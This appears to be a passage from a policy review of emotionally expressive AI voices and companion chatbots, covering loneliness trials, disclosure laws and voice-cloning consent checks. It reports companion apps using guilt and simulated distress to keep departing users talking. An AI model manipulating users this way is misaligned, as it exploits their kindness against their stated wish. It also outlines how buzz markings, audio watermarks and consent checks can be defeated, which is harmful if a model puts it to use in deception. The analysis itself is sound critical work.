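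The researchers also followed power users for up to three months. Emotional cues held steady or declined for most of them but kept increasing in a small group. Following the same people over time gives better evidence than a single snapshot, but the researchers still couldn't tell whether the assistant caused the changes, because they knew nothing about what else was happening in those people's lives.

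### Companionship and loneliness over time

Trials of typed chatbots can show what artificial companionship does without a voice. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes one of the largest, reported in a working paper from the economic research network CESifo. Researchers asked half of 12,365 French adults to have personal conversations with a chatbot for 28 days, while the others went about their normal lives. The chatbot group enjoyed the conversations but became lonelier and less satisfied with life than the control group, ate more meals alone, and spent less time with friends and family. Louis Fréget, one of the researchers, suggested that chatting may sometimes prolong brooding and leave people a little less inclined to go out.

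Other trials found no harm and little benefit. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports on 296 new university students who spent two weeks texting another student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend", or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), 183 people either chatted with a companion chatbot or played word games for 21 days, and the chatbot had no significant overall effect on their social lives. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, four weeks after the study, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

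By contrast, the marketing researcher Julian De Freitas and his colleagues ran five experiments in which lonely people felt less lonely after using a companion chatbot, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review. These results can both be true, because a conversation can comfort someone this evening and still leave her lonelier next month if it replaces a call to her sister.

Loneliness can also lead people to chatbots. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, an increase in chatbot use predicted an increase in loneliness. With a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted later chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling disconnected.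 Because the results depend so much on the questionnaire, they do not support a confident claim in either direction. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to lower well-being through less contact with people, which fits the French result but does not show whether the companionship or the reduced contact came first.

Most of the research on companionship by voice concerns older people, and its results are mostly encouraging. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a study of 291 older adults who lived alone and used an AI smart speaker. After two months, loneliness had eased among frequent users, and depression had fallen among both frequent and occasional users. In a 12-week study, 50 older people with chronic pain followed spoken routines with a voice assistant twice a day. Loneliness fell significantly in the group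 with an enhanced routine, and depression fell in both groups. *Interventions against loneliness and social isolation in older adults* cites a study in which people aged 75 and over reported less loneliness after using Amazon's Alexa. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults reported the same after using a chatbot.

It is harder to say how much of this improvement came from the voice. Among the 291 smart-speaker owners, people who were already feeling better may have talked more. Everyone in the chronic-pain study had the assistant, so nobody knows how they would have done without it. *The Influence of the Amazon Echo Dot on Loneliness Among Older Adults* (Suzuki, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared isolated people before and after they received a smart speaker, but they also received a smart light, $100 and the attention of a research team.

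*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) had a stronger design. The trial randomly assigned 73 lonely older people in and around Tokyo either to live with a small talking robot for four weeks or to a control group. But the robot connected its owners with human operators and family members, so the trial tested human company delivered through a machine. That may be a better product than an artificial friend, but the trial can't show how an artificial friend would affect people.

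These studies mostly looked for a drop in loneliness, so they could have missed dependence. An older woman could feel less lonely because of a smart speaker and also be very upset when it breaks. That may be a reasonable trade-off for someone who is housebound and has few visitors, but it would be much worse for someone who had stopped answering the telephone because the speaker was easier to talk to.

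There is even less evidence on adolescents. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) cites work in which voice agents showed promise in helping autistic adolescents manage daily routines, regulate their emotions and practise conversation. No trial appears to have tested whether an expressive voice makes teenagers more attached or dependent than a flat voice or text does. The average participant in the MIT and OpenAI trial was 40, so its results are a poor guide to 14-year-olds, who are still learning what to expect from a friend.

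### When a voice changes or disappears

Many users notice and dislike changes to an assistant. In Phang and colleagues' survey, power users and the comparison group both appeared sensitive to changes in ChatGPT's voice or personality, and power users reported slightly more distress. Because the survey asked about voice and personality together, it can't show which mattered more.

In August 2025 OpenAI announced that it would retire Standard Voice Mode the following month, but so many users objected that it kept the mode available for the time being. Some said the older voice felt warmer or gave fuller answers, although its replacement was more expressive by technical measures. People evidently get attached to a familiar manner of speaking, which a company can't recreate just by adding more emotion.

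Losing a synthetic voice can upset users for several reasons, and only some of them suggest dependence. A blind man who has listened to the same voice for years may understand it at three times normal speed, and he loses that skill when the voice is replaced. A commuter may miss a voice as she would miss a radio presenter who retired. Another user may have told the assistant things she has told nobody else, and feel that the only one who knew her has gone. All three might write an angry post, but only the third depends on the voice for an emotional need.

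Questionnaires on emotional dependence count distress at separation as a symptom, which makes sense when the distress is severe or lasting. But distress alone shows that something mattered to a person, not that it harmed her, just as grief for a friend doesn't prove that the friendship was harmful. Researchers would also need to know how long the distress lasted, whether it interfered with sleep or work, and whether the user had other people to turn to. It would help to ask about those people before a voice is changed, since someone who has just lost a favourite voice may exaggerate how much she needed it.

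Withdrawing a voice can also harm users, even if their bond with it was healthy. A company that spends a year encouraging people to confide in a voice and then removes it overnight hurts them by removing it, and if the bond was unhealthy, the company had already hurt them by encouraging it. OpenAI withdrew Sky in response to a complaint from the person the voice resembled, and users who liked it had to get used to another voice. In most cases a company could easily give a few weeks' notice, but a performer whose voice it had copied without permission could fairly object to waiting.

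### Appeals to stay

Some companion apps try to keep users from leaving, though the evidence comes from text conversations. De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six apps by having a language model play the user, exchange a few messages with a companion, and then say something like "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app and sorted the manipulative ones into six types. These included replies that implied the user was hurting the companion by leaving, pressed for an answer, ignored the goodbye, hinted that the user would miss something, or described physically holding the user back.

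Five of the six apps used such tactics. This part of the study used simulated users, so it shows what the apps do but not how people respond. In a separate experiment with members of the public, the tactics significantly increased how much people engaged with the chatbot after saying goodbye.

A voice might make these appeals more effective. "You're leaving already?" is harder to ignore in a voice that sounds hurt than as text on a screen. A full-duplex assistant can also start its appeal before the user has finished saying goodbye. Nobody appears to have tested this, and a voice could instead make the appeals less effective, since one that seems playful in writing may sound manipulative aloud.

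Even when the appeals keep a user talking longer, the extra minutes do not prove attachment. She may stay because she feels guilty, is curious about what the companion was going to tell her, or is annoyed and wants to say so. But an appeal to guilt is wrong even if it never makes anyone dependent, because the companion isn't hurt when she leaves and the company is using her kindness to keep her there.

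## Rules and proposals for emotionally expressive voices

A company can tell users that a voice is synthetic, alter its sound so that nobody mistakes it for a person, keep it from resembling a specific real person, or limit the emotion it shows. Lawmakers have so far relied mostly on disclosure. Disclosure works best for people who don't know they are talking to a machine, but most users of companion apps already know.

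### Saying that the speaker is an AI

In May 2018, Google played a recording in which Duplex, a program that phones businesses for its users, booked a haircut. Duplex said "um" and "mm-hmm", and the receptionist showed no sign of noticing that she was talking to software. After critics accused Google of deceiving her, the company promised to build in disclosure, and Duplex began introducing itself as Google's automated booking service. The receptionist had not chosen to use Duplex, and she would have learned from such an announcement that she was talking to software.

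Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act now requires developers to design systems that talk to people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI by the start of the conversation. The duty doesn't apply if this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The article has applied since August 2, 2026. The EU postponed most of the Act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 or later but left the disclosure duties in place, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. Among these duties, it delayed only the requirement to add machine-readable marks to synthetic content. Developers of systems already on the market had until December 2 to add them, according to Usercentrics' *The EU AI Act Deal*.

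The exception for obvious cases probably exempts many companion apps, since someone who installs an "AI friend" knows what it is, but it should not exempt a telephone agent with a natural voice. Article 50 also requires anyone who publishes a deepfake to label it, and the Act's definition covers realistic audio that resembles an existing person and falsely appears authentic. A licensed clone can fit that definition, so the performer's consent does not remove the duty to label it.

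Another part of the article requires companies that use emotion recognition on people to tell them so. Under the Act's preamble, detecting a whisper or a raised voice does not count as emotion recognition unless the software infers an emotion from it, such as sadness. It is unclear whether the duty applies to a speech model that softens its tone when a user sounds tearful, because the model may never compute anything labelled "sadness".

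Disclosure can greatly change people's behaviour when they would otherwise assume they were talking to a human. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, studied a financial company's sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. A voice chatbot that didn't identify itself sold as much as skilled staff. When it said at the start that it was a machine, purchases fell by almost 80 percent, and customers were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and empathetic. The chatbot was equally competent either way, so much of its success had depended on customers believing it was human. The experiment doesn't show that the informed customers made better decisions, because some may have turned down an offer that suited them.

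Schanke and colleagues found no such effect in their investment game, perhaps because players could already tell that the agent was automated.

There is less evidence on attachment. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) found in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* that written replies from an AI made people feel more heard than replies from humans, but that people felt less heard when they learned an AI had written the reply. Disclosure can therefore reduce comfort. But everybody in the MIT and OpenAI trial knew they were talking to ChatGPT, and heavier users still reported more dependence. Reminders are unlikely to prevent attachment in people who already know they are talking to an AI.

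### Making synthetic speech sound synthetic

A spoken notice lasts a few seconds, and anyone who joins the call later misses it. In *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* (Schneier on Security, 2025), security expert Bruce Schneier and computer scientist Barath Raghavan instead propose altering the voice itself. All talking AIs would use a ring modulator, the effect that gave the Daleks in *Doctor Who* their voices.

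A ring modulator multiplies a sound by a steady low tone. If *x* is the original speech, *f* the tone's frequency and *m* the strength of the effect, one way to write the result is

$$y(t)=(1-m)\,x(t)+m\,x(t)\cos(2\pi f t)$$

Multiplying two tones produces tones at the sum and difference of their frequencies. With *f* at 30 hertz, a 200-hertz component of the voice adds components at 170 and 230 hertz, which don't fit the regular pattern of frequencies in human speech. Listeners hear a buzz or flutter that they associate with robots after decades of television. Schneier and Raghavan suggest a frequency between 30 and 80 hertz and a strength of at least 20 percent.

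The effect works in any language and on a clip only a second long, and Schneier and Raghavan's demonstration took 50 lines of code. They say the effect leaves speech intelligible, but some blog commenters who played the samples disagreed. One with imperfect hearing found the stronger version almost too garbled to understand, another felt discomfort through headphones, and several thought the effect sounded like a bad telephone line. These few comments are weak evidence, but Schneier and Raghavan did not report a listening test.

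People who listen to synthetic speech all day are the most likely to suffer from a harsher sound. A blind user who listens at high speed needs the clearest voice available. The effect would also be wrong for someone like Alexis Bogan, who types her own words and plays them in a copy of her former voice. Schneier and Raghavan want people to know whether they are talking with a person, and anyone talking with Bogan is talking with a person. A rule of this kind should therefore exempt synthetic voices that people use to speak for themselves.

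A ring modulator also barely changes prosody, so a buzzing voice can still sound tender or hurt. Nass and Lee's listeners responded to the personalities of voices that were obviously artificial. Ring modulation would probably stop people from mistaking an assistant for a human, but not from growing fond of it.

Schneier and Raghavan accept that criminals could avoid the effect by using software without it. Criminals could also remove the effect. At a strength of 20 percent, the formula multiplies the speech by a number that is always between 0.6 and 1, so a program that works out the timing of the tone can divide by that number to recover the original speech. One reader argued that marking only honest companies' voices would leave people more vulnerable to criminals. Someone used to the buzz might take a voice without it as proof of a human caller.

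An inaudible watermark avoids the drawbacks of a harsher voice. Software alters the audio in a pattern that is too faint to hear but that a matching detector can recognise. The machine-readable marks that Article 50 requires can take this form, and OpenAI already adds a watermark to GPT‑Live. A watermark can help a newsroom or a bank check a recording, but it doesn't help a mother on the telephone unless her phone runs the detector.

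Watermarks can also be removed. *SoK: How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI models?* (Wen et al., 2025) tested nine watermarking schemes against 22 types of attack, and no scheme survived all of them. The tokenizers in speech models are one threat because they keep the information needed to rebuild the speech but discard much of the inaudible detail, which can include the watermark. A missing watermark therefore doesn't show that a recording is real.

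### Blocking a resemblance before release

These marks do little for the person copied, since a clearly labelled clone still uses her voice. To protect her, a service has to check for permission before it makes the clone.

In March 2025 Consumer Reports tested six voice cloning services and found that four failed to take basic steps against unauthorized cloning (*Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse*). NBC Miami reported how each service checked for consent. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only asked the customer to tick a box saying that the speaker had agreed. Resemble AI required a live recording, but the testers got past this by playing an old recording from a computer. Descript required the speaker to read out a specific consent statement.

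Descript's method was the best of the six, because a scammer who has an actor's interviews won't have a recording of her reading the statement Descript requires. But he could clone her voice with a service that only requires ticking a box, have the clone read the statement, and submit that recording to Descript. How well each service's check works therefore depends partly on its least careful competitor.

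Companies may also reserve their better checks for some customers. When reporters used ElevenLabs' $5 version to clone voices for Proof News' *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone’s Voice Without Consent*, the company pointed to a voice-verification step in its $99-a-month version.

Speechify has since added a script for the speaker to read, but apparently doesn't check that anyone reads it. UCLA law students tested the service for the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), addressed to the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general. They report that Speechify accepted a recording of any words, and that a customer could skip the script by uploading a file. They cloned Joe Biden's voice from a speech and had the clone repeat the message of the 2024 New Hampshire robocall. These are an advocacy group's allegations, but others could easily repeat the tests.

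A service can also keep a list of people whose voices customers may not clone. ElevenLabs calls these "no-go voices". In April 2026 Senator Maggie Hassan asked the company how many attempts to clone these voices it had detected and how many had succeeded, in letters published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026). She also wrote to Lovo, the company that Lehrman and Sage sued. ElevenLabs told reporters that it blocks the cloning of celebrities and public figures and uses automated and human reviews, according to Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026). It does not appear to have published the figures Hassan asked for.

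A list of celebrities doesn't help an unknown narrator. A service could let anyone join, but it would then hold identifying voice data on all of them, and a longer list also produces more false alarms. If software wrongly matches an innocent voice to any one name with probability *p*, and the comparisons are independent, the chance that it matches at least one of *N* names is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If a voice has a 0.1 percent chance of falsely matching each of 1,000 names, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 63 percent. An actress who naturally sounds like a star might be unable to clone her own voice. A match should therefore prompt a closer look at the customer's evidence of consent, not an automatic refusal.

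The same reasoning applies when a company screens its own voice persona, with software or by asking strangers whom the voice reminds them of. If many strangers name the same person, the company should check its casting brief and internal messages for signs that it wanted the voice to sound like that person.

Screening could create legal trouble for the company that does it. Liability under the NO FAKES bill depends on knowledge, so if 40 percent of listeners in a test named a particular actress, her lawyers could use the result as evidence that the company knew of the resemblance. Clear legal protection for companies that test and respond reasonably to the results would make them less reluctant to screen.

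### Laws on companion chatbots

Several governments have passed laws about AI that offers companionship. The table leaves out their rules on suicide and self-harm.

| Law | In force | Adults and minors | Extra rules for minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | November 5, 2025 | Notice at the start, at most once a day, and every three hours | None |
| California, SB 243 | January 1, 2026 | Notice if a reasonable person would be misled | Notice, a break reminder every three hours, limits on sexual content |
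| China, interim measures | July 15, 2026 | Notice, a reminder every two hours, an easy exit | No virtual partners or relatives, and a guardian's consent under 14 |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | January 1, 2027 | Notice if a reasonable person would believe it was human | Break reminders, and no simulated distress when the user wants to leave |
| Washington, HB 2225 | January 1, 2027 | Notice at the start and every three hours | Hourly notice, and no manipulative techniques to prolong an emotional relationship |

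New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) allows the New York notice to be spoken or written. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) lets an injured user sue for $1,000 per violation or actual losses, whichever is greater. An earlier version would also have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, according to California State Assembly's *SB 243*. Technology trade groups opposed that version, and the final law omits this requirement.

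Oregon and Washington restrict some practices that California does not, though only for minors. When a minor in Oregon wants to end a conversation, an AI companion may not generate a message that simulates emotional distress, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). Washington's forbidden techniques include excessive praise and simulated loneliness or guilt, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*.

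China's rules are the broadest. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that the government's December 2025 draft might cover either only companions or nearly every chatbot. The final measures of April 2026 apply to services that provide continuing emotional interaction, and exclude customer service, work assistants and education. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) is a full Japanese translation. The measures forbid providers to pander to users so much that they become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer. Providers may not make replacing social contact a goal. When a user asks to leave, by voice or otherwise, the service must promptly end the conversation.

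Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the maximum fine at about $30,000, which is very little for a large company. But regulators can also order a service to close, and app stores must check that a companion app has completed its safety assessment before listing it.

None of these laws regulates the sound of a voice. The Chinese measures expressly cover companionship by audio but set no limit on warmth, sighs or trembling. The American laws come closest in their exceptions. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) shows that California and Washington exempt stand-alone voice assistants only if they neither sustain a relationship nor produce output likely to elicit an emotional response. A more expressive voice could therefore bring a smart speaker under the law in those states. Oregon exempts stand-alone voice assistants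 without that condition, even though a voice on a smart speaker can be as emotionally expressive as one on a phone.

Washington's ban on simulated guilt might also cover a hurt tone of voice, though the legislature probably had words in mind. A line that looks harmless in writing, such as "Good night, then," can sound like a reproach when spoken, and a regulator who read only transcripts would miss it.

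### Which limits on emotion have support

A ban on pleading with users who try to leave has the best evidence behind it, since De Freitas and colleagues showed that such appeals keep people talking after they have said goodbye. It would also restrict users very little, because anyone who wants to stay still can. There is little reason to limit this protection to minors, as Oregon and Washington do.

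Timed reminders are much less promising. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial used ChatGPT for only a few minutes a day on average, so a three-hour reminder would have reached almost nobody. It might help a teenager who talks to a chatbot all night.

The evidence for making a neutral voice the default is mixed. Torre and colleagues found that people invested more with an agent that had a smiling voice, even after the agent had treated them badly, which is a reason for assistants to sound restrained when giving financial or medical advice. But the MIT and OpenAI trial produced no evidence that a neutral voice prevents dependence. Many people also find a flat voice tiring, and those who dislike it will change the setting or switch products.

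No experiment described so far tests a ban on assistants claiming to have feelings. The argument for a ban is that a claim like "I missed you today" is false, or at least that the company has no good grounds for making it. A ban would be easy to enforce in transcripts and would still allow an assistant to say that a story is sad.

Protections for minors also burden adult users, because companies must find out which users are minors. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that companies may also have to analyse conversations for signs of suicidal thinking and keep sensitive information about users' mental health. For a voice product, that could mean analysing recordings of people in distress.

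### Whether a machine should sound as if it cares

Listeners take a catch in a friend's voice as a sign of feeling, partly because most people can't easily produce one on purpose. A speech model can produce one at any moment, for millions of people. Opponents of expressive voices argue that a catch in a synthetic voice is a false signal even when the words are true.

The analogy with acting works well for a synthetic voice that reads fiction. Actors also express feelings they don't have, and nobody thinks an audiobook narrator wrongs her audience by sobbing in character, because her grief is part of the story. The analogy works badly for an assistant that tells a listener it will be lonely when she goes. It is speaking tenderly to her about her own life, and the company may profit from her response.

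*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), written for Google DeepMind, offers a way to separate such cases. It treats an assistant as part of a relationship between the AI, its user, its developer and society, and calls the assistant misaligned if it favours one of them at the undue expense of another. On this view, emotional expression is not wrong in itself. A voice can slow down to calm a frightened user, but sounding hurt when she says goodbye would serve the developer at her expense. However, the developer usually decides whether its own product meets this standard, and often has commercial reasons to approve it.

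In 2024, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 7014, a standard on "emulated empathy". It sets out ethical considerations and practices for designing and using systems that identify, respond to or simulate emotional states. The standard is voluntary, so it mainly helps companies that already want to be careful, or customers who write it into their contracts.

Defenders of expressive voices argue from the user's right to choose. An adult who finds a warm voice comforting, knowing that it is software, has made her own choice. People who have difficulty reading a screen, or who tire of monotonous speech, also have practical reasons to want expression. IAPP's *As chatbots go mainstream, new laws proliferate* remarks that the new bills in many ways try to "regulate loneliness" and decide what a healthy synthetic relationship looks like. It is reasonable to doubt that legislators know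 what makes such a relationship healthy.

Xin Yanyan, a researcher at Fudan University, finds the same dispute between countries in *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026), which compares China's draft with the New York and California laws. She argues that the American laws leave the relationship to the user's choice and intervene mainly over suicide and self-harm, but that China's approach assumes users are vulnerable and also tries to protect their other relationships.

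The argument from choice is strong when listeners choose the voice themselves, but often a business chooses for them. Hassan's letter notes that ElevenLabs advertised "hundreds of high quality flirty AI voices", which its customers can use on other people. Choice is also a poor defence of a voice that works against what the user has just decided, since someone who prefers a warm voice may still want to stop talking and go to bed. A sensible rule would let adults select an expressive voice, require a plainer alternative of equal quality, and forbid any use of emotion to overcome a user's stated wish.

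### A bedtime companion

Suppose a company makes a bedside speaker that chats, reads aloud and says good night in a low, warm voice. One buyer is a 72-year-old widower with some hearing loss, whose daughter lives abroad. He talks to the speaker for 25 minutes every night.

He knows it is a machine. A sentence at set-up and a brief spoken notice at the first conversation each day would satisfy New York's rule and would not harm him. Repeating the notice while he describes his wife's last illness would be unkind and teach him nothing. He would never hear a two-hour or three-hour reminder, although he would spend more than 12 hours a month with the speaker.

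His legal protection would depend on where he lived. California's law would probably cover the speaker because the device sustains a relationship, but it would require a notice only if he might be misled. Oregon's law would apparently exempt the speaker as a stand-alone device. China's rules would require guidance and prominent risk warnings for older users. American lawmakers have concentrated on children. However, *Kelly, Gillibrand Press AI Companies to Strengthen Protections for Seniors*, from Senator Kelly's office, reports that two senators have asked nine companies about their companion products and older users.

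A ring modulator would make the speaker harder for him to understand without correcting any false belief. An inaudible watermark would not inconvenience him, and could help identify the speech if someone recorded it and used it elsewhere.

The company should license the voice from an actor who knows that it will comfort lonely people at night, and should play it to strangers before release. The widower may instead ask for the voice of his wife, which he still has on an old answering machine. A service that accepts a ticked box as proof of consent would make the clone, but this company should refuse unless she agreed to such a use before she died. If she did agree, the clone would not wrong her, but hearing her every night might still not be good for him.

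The speaker can stay warm, because the evidence does not show that warmth itself causes dependence, and a flat voice would defeat the purpose of the product. It should never tell the user that it missed him, and when he says good night, it should reply and say nothing more. If he asks whether he can take a second sleeping tablet, it should answer in plain wording from a checked source instead of offering a soothing guess, and tell him to call a pharmacist if the answer depends on his other medicines.

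To notice dependence, the company could ask him a few questions once a month, during the day: whether he can sleep with the speaker off, how upset he would be to lose it, and when he last spoke to his daughter. This would be better than analysing everything he says in bed, which would be a serious intrusion. His answers could stay on the device unless he chose to share them. The company should also give him several weeks' notice before it changes the voice or ends the service.

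The company could learn more by randomly giving new buyers, with their agreement, either the warm voice or a plainer one for three months, followed by a week without the speaker. During that week, it would compare the two groups' sleep, distress and how often they contacted other people. If the buyers who had the warm voice did clearly worse without it, the company should make the plainer voice the default and tell anyone who switches to the warm one what the trial found.
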